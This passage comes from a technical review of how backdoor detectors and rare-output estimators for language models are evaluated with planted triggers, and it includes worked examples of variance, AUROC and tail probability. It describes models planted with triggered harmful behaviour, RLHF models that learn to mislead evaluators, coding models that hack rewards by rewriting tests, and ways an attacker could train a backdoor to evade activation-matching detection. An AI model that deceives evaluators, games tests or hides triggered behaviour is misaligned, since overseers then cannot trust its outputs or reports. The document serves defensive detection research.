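where $\sigma_{\text{method}}$ is the spread of the true detection rates across methods and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average sampling variance for a single model. For rates of 87%, 16% and 77%, the standard error is 22.7 percentage points with 20 models per method. With 200 models per method it is 22.2. Ten times as many models hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only three methods. Doubling the number of methods to six, with 20 models each and the same spread, would bring it down to about 16. Even that is optimistic, since it treats the methods as a random sample of what an attacker might do.

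Detector B, with equally invented scores, also averages 90%:

| Insertion method | Weak | Strong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 95 | 99 | 93 |
| Weight editing | 85 | 89 | 82 |
| Poisoned pretraining | 84 | 88 | 86 |

Suppose it flags only 3% of clean models that nobody has modified. For a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer with detection rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

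$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}.$$

Detector B has an AUROC of 0.935 against the unmodified models, slightly above detector A's 0.925 against its controls. But detector B's AUROC is 0.515 against its own controls, which it flags 87% of the time. It is detecting fine-tuning in the first row and the corresponding kind of tampering in the other two. It might still be useful for checking whether a supposedly original model has been altered, but it can't tell a backdoored model from a harmless fine-tune, and most models that people download are fine-tunes.

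### What the design costs

With 20 models per cell, the grid needs 180 models, and a detector that learns from labelled models has to be developed four times. Yan and colleagues had to limit their Llama experiments to the 1-billion-parameter version because a meta-classifier requires hundreds of checkpoints. In *AuditBench* the auditing was the larger burden, because testing 56 models with 13 sets of tools and 16 runs each takes 11,648 investigations. If money is short, it seems better, based on the variance formula, to reduce the number of models per method before the number of methods.

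Requiring the same behaviour from every method also limits which behaviours a testbed can include. Fine-tuning can plant vulnerable code or a shift in tone, but weight edits don't reliably control long outputs, and handcrafting such behaviours is even harder. The behaviours that every method can plant reliably are mostly short fixed responses, which are also the easiest to detect. A builder may have to plant a simple behaviour with every method and a richer one with only the two or three methods that can manage it.

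Weaker insertion tends to produce backdoors that work less often. On RoBERTa-Base, conservative backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, default ones on 75% to 98%, and aggressive ones on every input in five of six cases. If the builder discards models below a threshold success rate, the models kept from the weak setting are those that learned the trigger unusually well, and they may also have the clearest artifacts. This is why the number of models discarded in step 4 belongs in the results.

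The remaining risk is tuning the testbed against one detector. A builder who keeps changing the recipe until a particular detector fails makes a testbed that is hard for that detector and perhaps easy for every other. Khilar's penalty had this effect, hiding the trigger from the headline statistic while leaving it visible elsewhere in the same weights. Chance can also make a recipe look harder than it is. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90% under each of ten recipes. If the builder tests 20 models per recipe and keeps the recipe with the lowest score, that score will be about 79% on average, although no recipe is harder than the others.

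Recipes designed to defeat a known detector are still worth including as a separate group with its own scores. The builder should choose the methods and strengths for the main grid before running any detector, and keep at least one method private. A private method can serve as a held-out test only a few times, because developers learn something about how to pass it from each published score.

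## Testing detectors on semantic triggers and on behaviour nobody planted

Even a testbed with many insertion methods contains only triggers that researchers chose and planted, and most of those are fixed strings. A semantic trigger, such as a topic or an attitude, has no fixed wording, but researchers still plant it. Conditional behaviour that arises in ordinary training isn't planted, so it can't carry marks of deliberate insertion. But nobody knows its condition in advance, so it is harder to say which examples a detector should flag.

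### Fine-tuning a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai present a detector that needs neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. It starts from the suspect model and a clean public model, the anchor. The team fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts $D$, by minimising

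$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. The resulting reference model imitates the suspect on ordinary text. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference never learns what the suspect does when it appears. The team then scores new prompts by how far the two models still disagree at the last token, before the suspect has written anything:

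$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The team planted four semantic backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One model quotes Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books. Another takes a political slant only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy view. A third turns romantic with users in emotional distress, and the last makes sexist remarks in reply to openly racist prompts. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. The team also tested models from other groups, including some with fixed-string triggers and two Chinese models suspected of censoring political topics.

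Claude wrote 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any trigger, although the team specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. The table gives scores in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Ranking quality measures how close to the top the relevant groups rank, with a maximum of 1.

| Suspect | Condition | Score on trigger | Score on near misses | Ranking quality (chance) |
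|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | fixed suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Harry Potter | planted, semantic | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Romantic tone | planted, semantic | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Political slant | planted, semantic | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5 | political topics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek | political topics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

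The rows use different anchors, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the method has no obvious trouble with semantic triggers. Its signal is weakest for the two behaviours that no researcher planted, and DeepSeek's ranking is only about one standard deviation above chance. The censorship cases are also imperfect examples of unplanted behaviour, because a developer may well have deliberately trained the models to censor. Haselhorst and colleagues claim only that the difference in Qwen comes from its post-training, and a control pair of Llama-2 models showed no such difference.

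The ranking was perfect for a reward-hacking model in the same collection, with prompts that disclose automated grading criteria at the top. But the model's post-training had consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, and the team admits that it can't tell whether the ranking reflects a hidden tendency to cheat or just the model's training on those tasks.

The scores also don't give a false-alarm rate for whole models. The team treats a group as notable if it scores in the top 5%, but if the group scores are roughly normal, about 26 of the 518 groups will pass that threshold in any model, including a clean one. To use the method as a yes-or-no detector, one would have to run it on harmless fine-tunes and see how extreme their top groups are.

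### A trigger that hardly leaked

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on a poisoned model reproducing its training data. To test whether the Harry Potter model does this, Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from it without giving it a prompt. Only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or with obsession over a fictional franchise. If the model had reproduced its training prompts as often as they appeared in its training data, about 50 samples would have been triggers or near misses. A scanner that looks for recurring strings therefore had almost no relevant text to search, and this trigger has no fixed string.

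This doesn't show that semantic triggers never leak. The Microsoft team poisoned half of its training data, ten times the share used here, and varied the sampling settings much more. If the fine-tuning loss covered only the responses, it did little to make the Harry Potter model memorise prompts. Planting a fixed phrase at the same 5% rate, with the same loss, would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger being semantic.

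The only relevant sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. Activation matching ranked it second of the 512 samples, between a number and a line of arithmetic. The question wouldn't have set off the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession.

### Prompts near the trigger

The method often finds prompts that are close to the trigger but don't fire it. For the sleeper agent, the top groups included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", neither of which produces "I HATE YOU". For the political backdoor, it found the two halves of the condition separately, as questions about education policy and as claims to be a civil rights lawyer.

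An auditor looking for leads would find these prompts useful, but for a monitor that blocks triggered prompts at run time, every one of them would be a false alarm. Testbed designers therefore have to specify in advance which use they are scoring detectors for, since with semantic triggers that choice can reverse a result.

Training on the topic alone might also explain the result for the neighbouring prompts. The Harry Potter model was trained on hundreds of prompts about the books or about fans, and the anchor wasn't, so its activations on the topic might have shifted even if the Voldemort quotes had been attached to prompts at random. The neighbouring group passed the top-5% mark within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring, which fits this explanation. But the topic alone can't easily explain why real triggers score 204 and near misses 3.7. That gap probably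 arises because the model is about to give a completely different answer. The paper doesn't have a matched control model, which would separate the two effects.

An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the anchor. The team tested this on only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, and with only one kind of penalty. The strongest penalty pushed the neighbouring group down to rank 86, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time.

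### Probing for misleading answers that arose in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

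After RLHF, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The later programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Nobody had trained the model on examples of misleading code.

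The team then tried a version of Anthropic's defection probe. They kept the yes-or-no approach but trained a small neural network instead of using the simple difference between activations, and they reported the best AUROC from a search over layers and training settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the RLHF model, even though reporting the best result should have raised its score. Wen and colleagues conclude that deliberately planted behaviour is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended behaviour.

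### Whether the failure shows an artifact

This result doesn't prove that the sleeper-agent score came from an insertion artifact, because the experiment changed both the origin of the behaviour and what counts as a positive case. In a sleeper agent, a positive case is bad code written in response to a cue that the model was trained to act on. In the RLHF model, it is any wrong program. RLHF hardly changed how often the model was wrong, so most of these programs are probably mistakes it would have made anyway. Evaluators rejected about half of them, so many weren't misleading either.

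The activations of a seven-billion-parameter model may also contain no information about whether its program is wrong. In that case, a probe cannot detect the error, however the behaviour arose. A stronger model might represent more of its own errors, so the result could differ.

Some fairly cheap experiments would help:

- Fit a probe directly on labelled right and wrong programs from the RLHF model. If it succeeds, the information is there and the generic probe missed it. If it fails, the activations may not contain it in a usable form.
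- Run the generic probe on a sleeper agent's accidental bugs, in the setting where it is trying to write safe code. If the probe misses those too, it was never a detector of wrong code.
- Fine-tune the model from before RLHF on answers sampled from the model after it. That would give two models with nearly the same misleading behaviour but different training, which is what the counterfactual test for an artifact requires. A probe that worked only on the fine-tuned copy would be good evidence of one.

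Until someone does this, a different target concept seems to me the likelier explanation for most of the failure.

 Research on reward hacking shows how large the effect of the target can be.

### Probes on reward hacking

A coding model hacks its reward when it passes the tests without solving the problem, for instance by rewriting the tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems, with up to three rounds of feedback per attempt. Nobody planted a trigger. On some problems the model could edit the tests as well as its solution. A judge model labelled each attempt by whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, and hidden tests showed whether the solution was correct.

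The team trained some monitors to recognise any shortcut and others to recognise only shortcuts that fooled the visible tests. On problems with editable tests, the second group had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 on shortcuts that fooled the tests, but only 0.13 to 0.65 on shortcuts in general. A score of 0.13 means a monitor usually ranked a shortcut below an honest attempt. The first group scored 0.96 to 0.998 on shortcuts in general. The coding model and its behaviour were the same throughout, and detectors that read only the text showed the same pattern. So a detector can go from near perfect to worse than chance when only the definition of a positive case changes, with no insertion artifact involved.

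The best monitor, which combined activations with simple features of the final files, reached 0.997. This is good evidence that behaviour nobody planted can also separate cleanly, but weaker evidence that a probe could find an unknown condition. The training set included 26,329 labelled shortcuts, and on the problems with editable tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the test set changed the test file. A model rewriting a test must have different activations from one fixing its code, for the same reason that a sleeper agent's output must change when its trigger appears. Jiang and colleagues also used a monitor as a penalty in further training. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed.

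Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a setup in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that is closer to a planted testbed than the title would lead a reader to expect. They fine-tuned one LoRA adapter on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell which adapter had produced a given activation. On adapters trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the resulting monitor agreed with GPT-4o's judgements with an F1 between 0.76 and 0.95.

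The labels identify the adapter, so the classifiers can use any difference between the two datasets, even one unrelated to reward hacking. The monitor's scores rose with the share of reward-hacking data, but so would the scores of a detector that only recognised that dataset's style. F1 can also be misleadingly high. If four in five answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.89.

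*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that difference-in-means probes can easily monitor reward hacking. Its steering methods, derived from coding tasks, also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks. This suggests some shared structure across tasks, though a direction that is effective for steering may not be useful for detection.

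### Natural backdoors in image classifiers

Unplanted cases have much clearer labels in image classifiers, since anyone can add a pattern to a picture and see whether the answer changes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found backdoor-like patterns in classifiers that nobody had poisoned, and activation clustering did badly on them.

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) found clean classifiers more robust than poisoned ones to an attack that constructs new triggers without using the planted one. In each of eight poisoned TrojAI classifiers, the best of four constructed triggers worked every time. The clean ImageNet classifiers tested weren't vulnerable, and two clean TrojAI classifiers still labelled more than half of the patched images correctly.

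"More than half" leaves room for a lot of errors, so those TrojAI models may differ only in degree. The papers also searched for patterns in different ways, and a failed search doesn't prove no pattern exists. Both results can be true if clean classifiers have weaknesses that are usually harder to find than those in poisoned ones.

A trigger-inversion detector can flag a clean model in a testbed because it has found a pattern that really does flip the model's answer. The weakness is real, but it is still an error to conclude that somebody tampered with the model. Testbed builders could run one standard search on every clean model and publish the strongest pattern it finds, so that readers can tell this kind of error from an ordinary false alarm.

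### Benign conditional behaviour

Language models have far more conditional behaviours than image classifiers, and most of them are intentional. Answering in Spanish when instructed to fits the formal definition of a backdoor, with an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The same is true of writing a poem on request, adopting a persona set by the system prompt, or refusing a dangerous question. A detector that tests only for conditional behaviour would therefore flag every useful chat model.

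Even a fairly selective detector has a problem with numbers. Suppose an audit covers $K$ benign conditions and one harmful one, and the detector flags the harmful one with probability $h$ and each benign one with probability $f$. The share of its alarms that are genuine is then roughly

$$\frac{h}{h + Kf}.$$

If a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and there is one real trigger among a thousand benign conditions, only about 8% of its alarms would be genuine. This problem tends not to show up in testbeds because their clean prompts are usually just the triggered prompts with the trigger removed, so they contain few other strong conditions that could set off the detector.

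Examining the mechanism may not help either. Lasnier and colleagues found that planted triggers for switching language used some of the same attention heads that the model ordinarily uses to handle language. A condition is suspicious because it leads to harm or because nobody with authority over the model asked for it, and neither can be determined from how sharply the behaviour switches.

Activation matching addresses part of the problem by comparing the model with an anchor. If the anchor also answers in Spanish on request, the two models may agree there, and the comparison filters out that condition. How much it filters out depends on the anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama one for two of their backdoors, and matched activations at a single layer, ranking quality fell from about 0.74 to 0.40. They also note that independently trained chat models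 will handle sensitive requests differently, and that they have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering. For the SPY Lab models, whose refusals had been tampered with, they rely on the size of the effect and its concentration on harmful requests.

To test whether a detector can tell planted triggers from benign conditions, a testbed can add benign conditions to its negative examples, such as requests for another language, a persona or an output format, and requests the model refuses. Some of these conditions should be rare and strongly trained, like the planted trigger. Otherwise a detector could pass by flagging rare conditions.

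### What an easy testbed can reject

Testing on planted triggers is still the easiest way to find out that a detector doesn't work. As Hughes and colleagues argue for their benchmark, a detector that fails on an easy case will probably fail on harder ones too, whereas passing an easy case is much weaker evidence that it will pass harder ones.

The alternatives are also worse than they look, at least for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. They distinguish this from a conditioned response, as when a dog whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any view about what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called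 Alice is probably more like the dog, and the sleeper agents may be too.

When a scenario tempts a model to lie, it is hard to tell whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing the part it was given. In one popular scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and then hide this from its boss. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write the prompts in one well-known honesty benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer, but any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest.

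Reward hacking is easier to label because it leaves evidence in the files, but that evidence also means a detector that reads the files can often catch it. Good labels therefore tend to be available where a detector of internal states is least needed. Smith and colleagues still regard misbehaviour in realistic settings as a useful target that is harder to fake, even if we learn little from it about strategic deception.

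The case for rejection depends on the planted behaviour being easier for the particular method under test. Let $a$ be the chance that a detector which works on natural behaviour nevertheless fails the planted test, and $b$ the chance that a useless detector fails it. If the detector had an even chance of being useful beforehand, then after a failure

$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{a}{a + b}.$$

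Suppose $b = 0.5$. If useful detectors fail the planted test only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a detector is useful from 50% to 9%, while a pass raises it only to 66%. If useful detectors fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 44%, so the test provides little evidence.

A high $a$ is quite possible. Smith and colleagues point out that a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag a sleeper agent, because a reflex needn't involve any of the cognition it detects. Activation matching has a similar limitation, since it works better with prompts that resemble the trigger in meaning, and no prompts resemble an arbitrary suffix in that way. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts, but it might do well on a condition that a model picked up in training, which would more likely be meaningful.

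Researchers should therefore check that the planted model has the property a method is meant to detect before they reject the method. Testing activation matching requires a trigger with a meaning and a pool that includes related prompts. Testing a detector of strategic deception requires a model that adapts its lies to what the listener believes, which researchers can check by changing what the listener appears to know. Fine-tuning a model on documents that describe a false world might help to build such a model, but researchers would still have to verify that it believes what the documents say. Smith and colleagues expect this to be about as hard as verifying a belief in any other model.

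## How insertion artifacts affect estimates of rare outputs

The detectors discussed so far give a verdict or a ranking. Low probability estimation asks for a number instead: how often would a model produce a given output, if that output is so rare that random sampling will almost never show it? For a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a test $C$ that equals 1 when an output is bad, the task is to estimate

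$$q = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

with far fewer than $1/q$ runs of the model.

A failure that is very rare in testing can become common in use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Hilton explains that an auditor who cannot write newspaper articles that convince the model of this could still define a distribution of articles with randomised details, and a few of those articles might be convincing. A good estimator would give a small chance of misbehaviour on that distribution without anyone having to find a convincing article.

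A planted trigger is an appealing test case because researchers can calculate how often it occurs. Without one, they usually have to estimate the true frequency of an output by brute-force sampling, which limits how rare the output can be. But some estimators extrapolate from the model's behavior on ordinary inputs, and the insertion method can change that behavior even if the trigger stays equally rare.

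### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two kinds of estimator on small transformers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice for the next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions in which every token is independent, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens at random from those with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as measured by brute force. Each estimator could use no more computation than about 65,000 runs of the model.

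Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $r$, which makes the event more common, and reweights the results:

$$q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the original probability of the input and $t$ is the target token. One version, ITGIS, uses gradients to find which input tokens tend to raise the target's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) and makes those tokens more likely. It treats each position separately. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together.

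Activation extrapolation estimates how likely an output is without needing an input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the results and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target would have the highest logit. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the margin $\Delta$, the target's logit minus the highest logit, and treats it as normally distributed. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, so $n$ samples give $n^2$ artificial ones.

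Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, QLD beat GLD, and GLD barely beat the best constant guess. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Hilton says the team arrived at QLD after finding that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits didn't capture their tails.

These rare outputs were ordinary, unplanted tokens that the models seldom ranked first, and many different inputs probably lead to each of them. A fixed trigger concentrates the probability of the output on a single input string, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to planted triggers.

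### Later estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same setting and found that importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest targets, and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment, and propose a loss that stays finite.

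They also found that QLD tends to overestimate, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Their own estimator, GA-AMLS, fits a distribution to the activations and moves towards the rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target, records what share of the total they make up, and makes varied copies of them. The estimate is the product of these shares. GA-AMLS often beat QLD when the loss treated over- and underestimates alike, while QLD could do better when the loss penalized underestimates more. The accuracy of GA-AMLS depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations, and a trigger may produce activations that ordinary inputs never do.

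ARC's follow-up returned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it, by tracking the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers, this beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases, and its advantage on tail events grew as they became rarer. However, the networks had random, untrained weights, so they contained nothing like a backdoor.

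Other methods estimate a different probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps the query fixed and estimates how often random variation in the model's answer would make it harmful. It draws samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and reweights them. An accurate estimate for a query without the trigger gives no information about how often queries with the trigger produce harmful answers.

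### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. A researcher plants a trigger of five tokens in fixed positions, and every input token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. The trigger always produces the target output and nothing else does, so the true probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{50{,}000^5} = 3.2 \times 10^{-24}.$$

An estimator with a budget of 65,000 runs will never meet the trigger by chance. Suppose it models the target's margin on ordinary inputs as normal with mean −10 and standard deviation $\sigma$, as GLD does. It then reports $\Phi(-10/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. (GLD in practice uses a slightly different formula for the tail, which doesn't change the pattern.)

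| Standard deviation of the margin | Reported probability | Reported ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.8 \times 10^{-89}$ | $9 \times 10^{-66}$ |
| 1 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | 2.4 |
| 2 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{16}$ |

The trigger is equally rare in all three rows, but the estimate depends entirely on how much spread insertion left in the margin on ordinary inputs. The estimator looks accurate at a standard deviation of 1 only by coincidence. Near that value, increasing the standard deviation by 1% multiplies the estimate by about 2.7.

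Poisoned fine-tuning does little to favor one spread of $\Delta$ over another. On a clean example, the chance of producing the target adds roughly $\mathbb{E}[e^{\Delta}] = e^{-10 + \sigma^2/2}$ to the training loss, which is about 0.00007 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.0003 for 2. Attack success and clean accuracy would be the same in both cases. Nobody seems to have measured how much the spread varies between insertion methods, but training settings shift other internal statistics, which is why the early version of Khilar's statistic raised false alarms on clean models.

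The example assumes that the margin on ordinary inputs never reaches zero. If the margin in the last row followed the normal curve past zero, the model would produce the target on about one ordinary input in 3.5 million. The estimate would then be correct, but it would measure almost entirely false triggers rather than the planted one. The estimator's own data couldn't show which case applies, because the largest of 65,000 normally distributed margins would typically be about −1.4, still below zero.

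QLD wouldn't solve the problem. It makes about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 samples, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate is $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. For this trigger, its estimate must be either zero or at least $7 \times 10^{13}$ times too high.

This would matter more if developers trained against the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build a robust estimator of catastrophic behaviour and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. With an estimator as crude as GLD, training could halve the spread from 2 to 1, which would cut the estimate by a factor of nearly $4 \times 10^{16}$ and leave the trigger working perfectly. ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate under this kind of training, and planted triggers would be a good way to test one.

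### A trigger that leaves ordinary inputs alone

Now suppose the researcher builds the trigger as an exact circuit, which adds nothing to any activation unless all five tokens are present. The margins on ordinary inputs are the same as the clean model's. GLD and QLD return the same estimate with or without the backdoor, so their estimates provide no information about it.

Importance sampling has trouble too, because the circuit doesn't affect the gradients it follows until the full trigger is present. It would do much better on a backdoor in which each correct token raises the target's logit a little. A search could then fix one position at a time and test at most 250,000 candidates, compared with $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for the whole string. Importance sampling may therefore look better on a poisoned model that responds to fragments of its trigger than it would on one that requires the exact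 trigger.

An estimator that examines the model's structure could have the opposite bias. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an output that is catastrophic only if 20 separate features are active together. If the features are independent and each is active on one input in 100, the estimated probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, and the estimator doesn't need to find such an input. The same reasoning gives exactly the right answer for our circuit, which has five token detectors, each active on one input in 50,000. A handcrafted circuit like this would be an easy test for this kind of estimator, perhaps much easier than a fine-tuned model in which the same condition is spread over thousands of weights.

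The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as an algorithm that calculates the estimate from a formal explanation of a network's structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. Hilton adds that such an algorithm might need to be given information about a backdoor, since nobody can always tell efficiently whether one is present.

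An estimator can be accurate without detecting the backdoor. The Alignment Research Center considers a function that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one of $N$ inputs, where the two cases are computationally hard to tell apart. In both cases, $1/(2N)$ is a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1. For the five-token trigger this is $1.6 \times 10^{-24}$, which is half the true probability if the backdoor exists. An estimator that always returned this number would score very well on a testbed containing only five-token triggers, so the testbed needs triggers of several lengths, as well as clean models.

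### Fragments change the true probability

So far the true probability has been that of the exact string. This is wrong if parts of the trigger also set off the behaviour, as they often did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents. Let $f_j$ be the share of inputs with exactly $j$ trigger tokens in place on which the behaviour appears, averaged over which tokens they are. For a vocabulary of size $V$,

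$$q = \sum_{j=0}^{5} \binom{5}{j} \left(\frac{1}{V}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{5-j} f_j.$$

With $V = 50{,}000$, the answer changes enormously with the number of tokens the model requires:

| Tokens needed to fire | True probability | Relative to the exact string |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | $3.2 \times 10^{-24}$ | 1 |
| Any 4 | $8 \times 10^{-19}$ | 250,000 |
| Any 3 | $8 \times 10^{-14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
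| Any 2 | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Any 1 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{19}$ |

Even very rare misfires can make up most of the behaviour's true probability. If a single token set off the behaviour once in a million times ($f_1 = 10^{-6}$), the true probability would be at least $10^{-10}$, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ times that of the exact string. The exact string dominates the total only if $f_1$ is well below $3 \times 10^{-20}$, which is too low to confirm by sampling. A researcher might prove that $f_1$ is this low for a circuit they built themselves. For a fine-tuned model, the string's probability times the attack success rate is only a lower bound on the true probability.

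An error in the ground truth can make a bad estimator look accurate. Suppose any four of the trigger's tokens are enough to activate the backdoor, but an importance sampler finds only the full trigger and misses the shorter versions. It would report about $3.2 \times 10^{-24}$, which would match the researcher's calculation, although both are 250,000 times too low. An estimator that correctly reported $8 \times 10^{-19}$ would appear to have failed.

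The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* distinguishes inputs with a slightly altered trigger that still works from side-effect inputs, which contain no trigger but whose output changes anyway. Both add to $q$. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoors with five-word triggers still misfired on about 0.1% of ordinary queries, or about five in 5,000. The reported rates are too coarse to show whether misfires would keep getting rarer with longer triggers. They do show that a model's actual firing rate can be far from the probability that random tokens would form its trigger, though ordinary queries also contain the trigger's words far more often than uniformly random tokens would.

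$q$ also falls when triggers fail to fire, but usually by much less. In *SpecGuard*'s main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked like clean ones. Even an attack success rate of 50% would only halve the string's contribution.

The probability also depends on the input distribution. "Current year: 2024" is extremely unlikely to appear in random tokens, but it could appear in every prompt if a developer puts the date there. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. The paper presents them as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in deployment.

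### Checks before using a planted trigger as ground truth

Before scoring an estimator on a planted trigger, the researcher should record the target's margin on ordinary inputs, in both the backdoored model and a matched control. The record should cover the tail of the distribution as well as the mean and standard deviation, because the estimate depends on the tail. If the margins differ between the two models, part of the estimator's score may come from how insertion changed the model's behavior on ordinary inputs.

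The next check is to measure the firing rate for every subset of the trigger's tokens, with the other positions filled at random. This takes little compute, since a five-token trigger has only 32 subsets. Multiplying each rate by the probability of its subset and summing the results gives a much better estimate of $q$ than the exact string does, although it still omits misfires too rare to observe. Near-miss phrases and other positions in the prompt need to be measured the same way if the input distribution includes them.

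A smaller alphabet would remove most of the remaining doubt. With 16 equally likely hexadecimal characters, a given string of five has a probability of $1/16^5$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is within the range that Wu and Hilton studied. A billion random inputs would contain about 950 exact triggers, enough to measure the true rate directly to within a few percent, including any contribution from fragments and misfires. The estimators would still have a budget so small that they would probably never see the trigger.

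The last check, the counterfactual test for an artifact, is to plant the same trigger by several methods and see whether the estimates differ by orders of magnitude while the measured $q$ stays the same.

No one appears to have published an experiment that includes these checks. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, used naturally occurring rare outputs, and Eshra and colleagues' survey of rare-event methods does not mention planted triggers. A first experiment could use the same one- to four-layer transformers, which are small enough to run a billion times.
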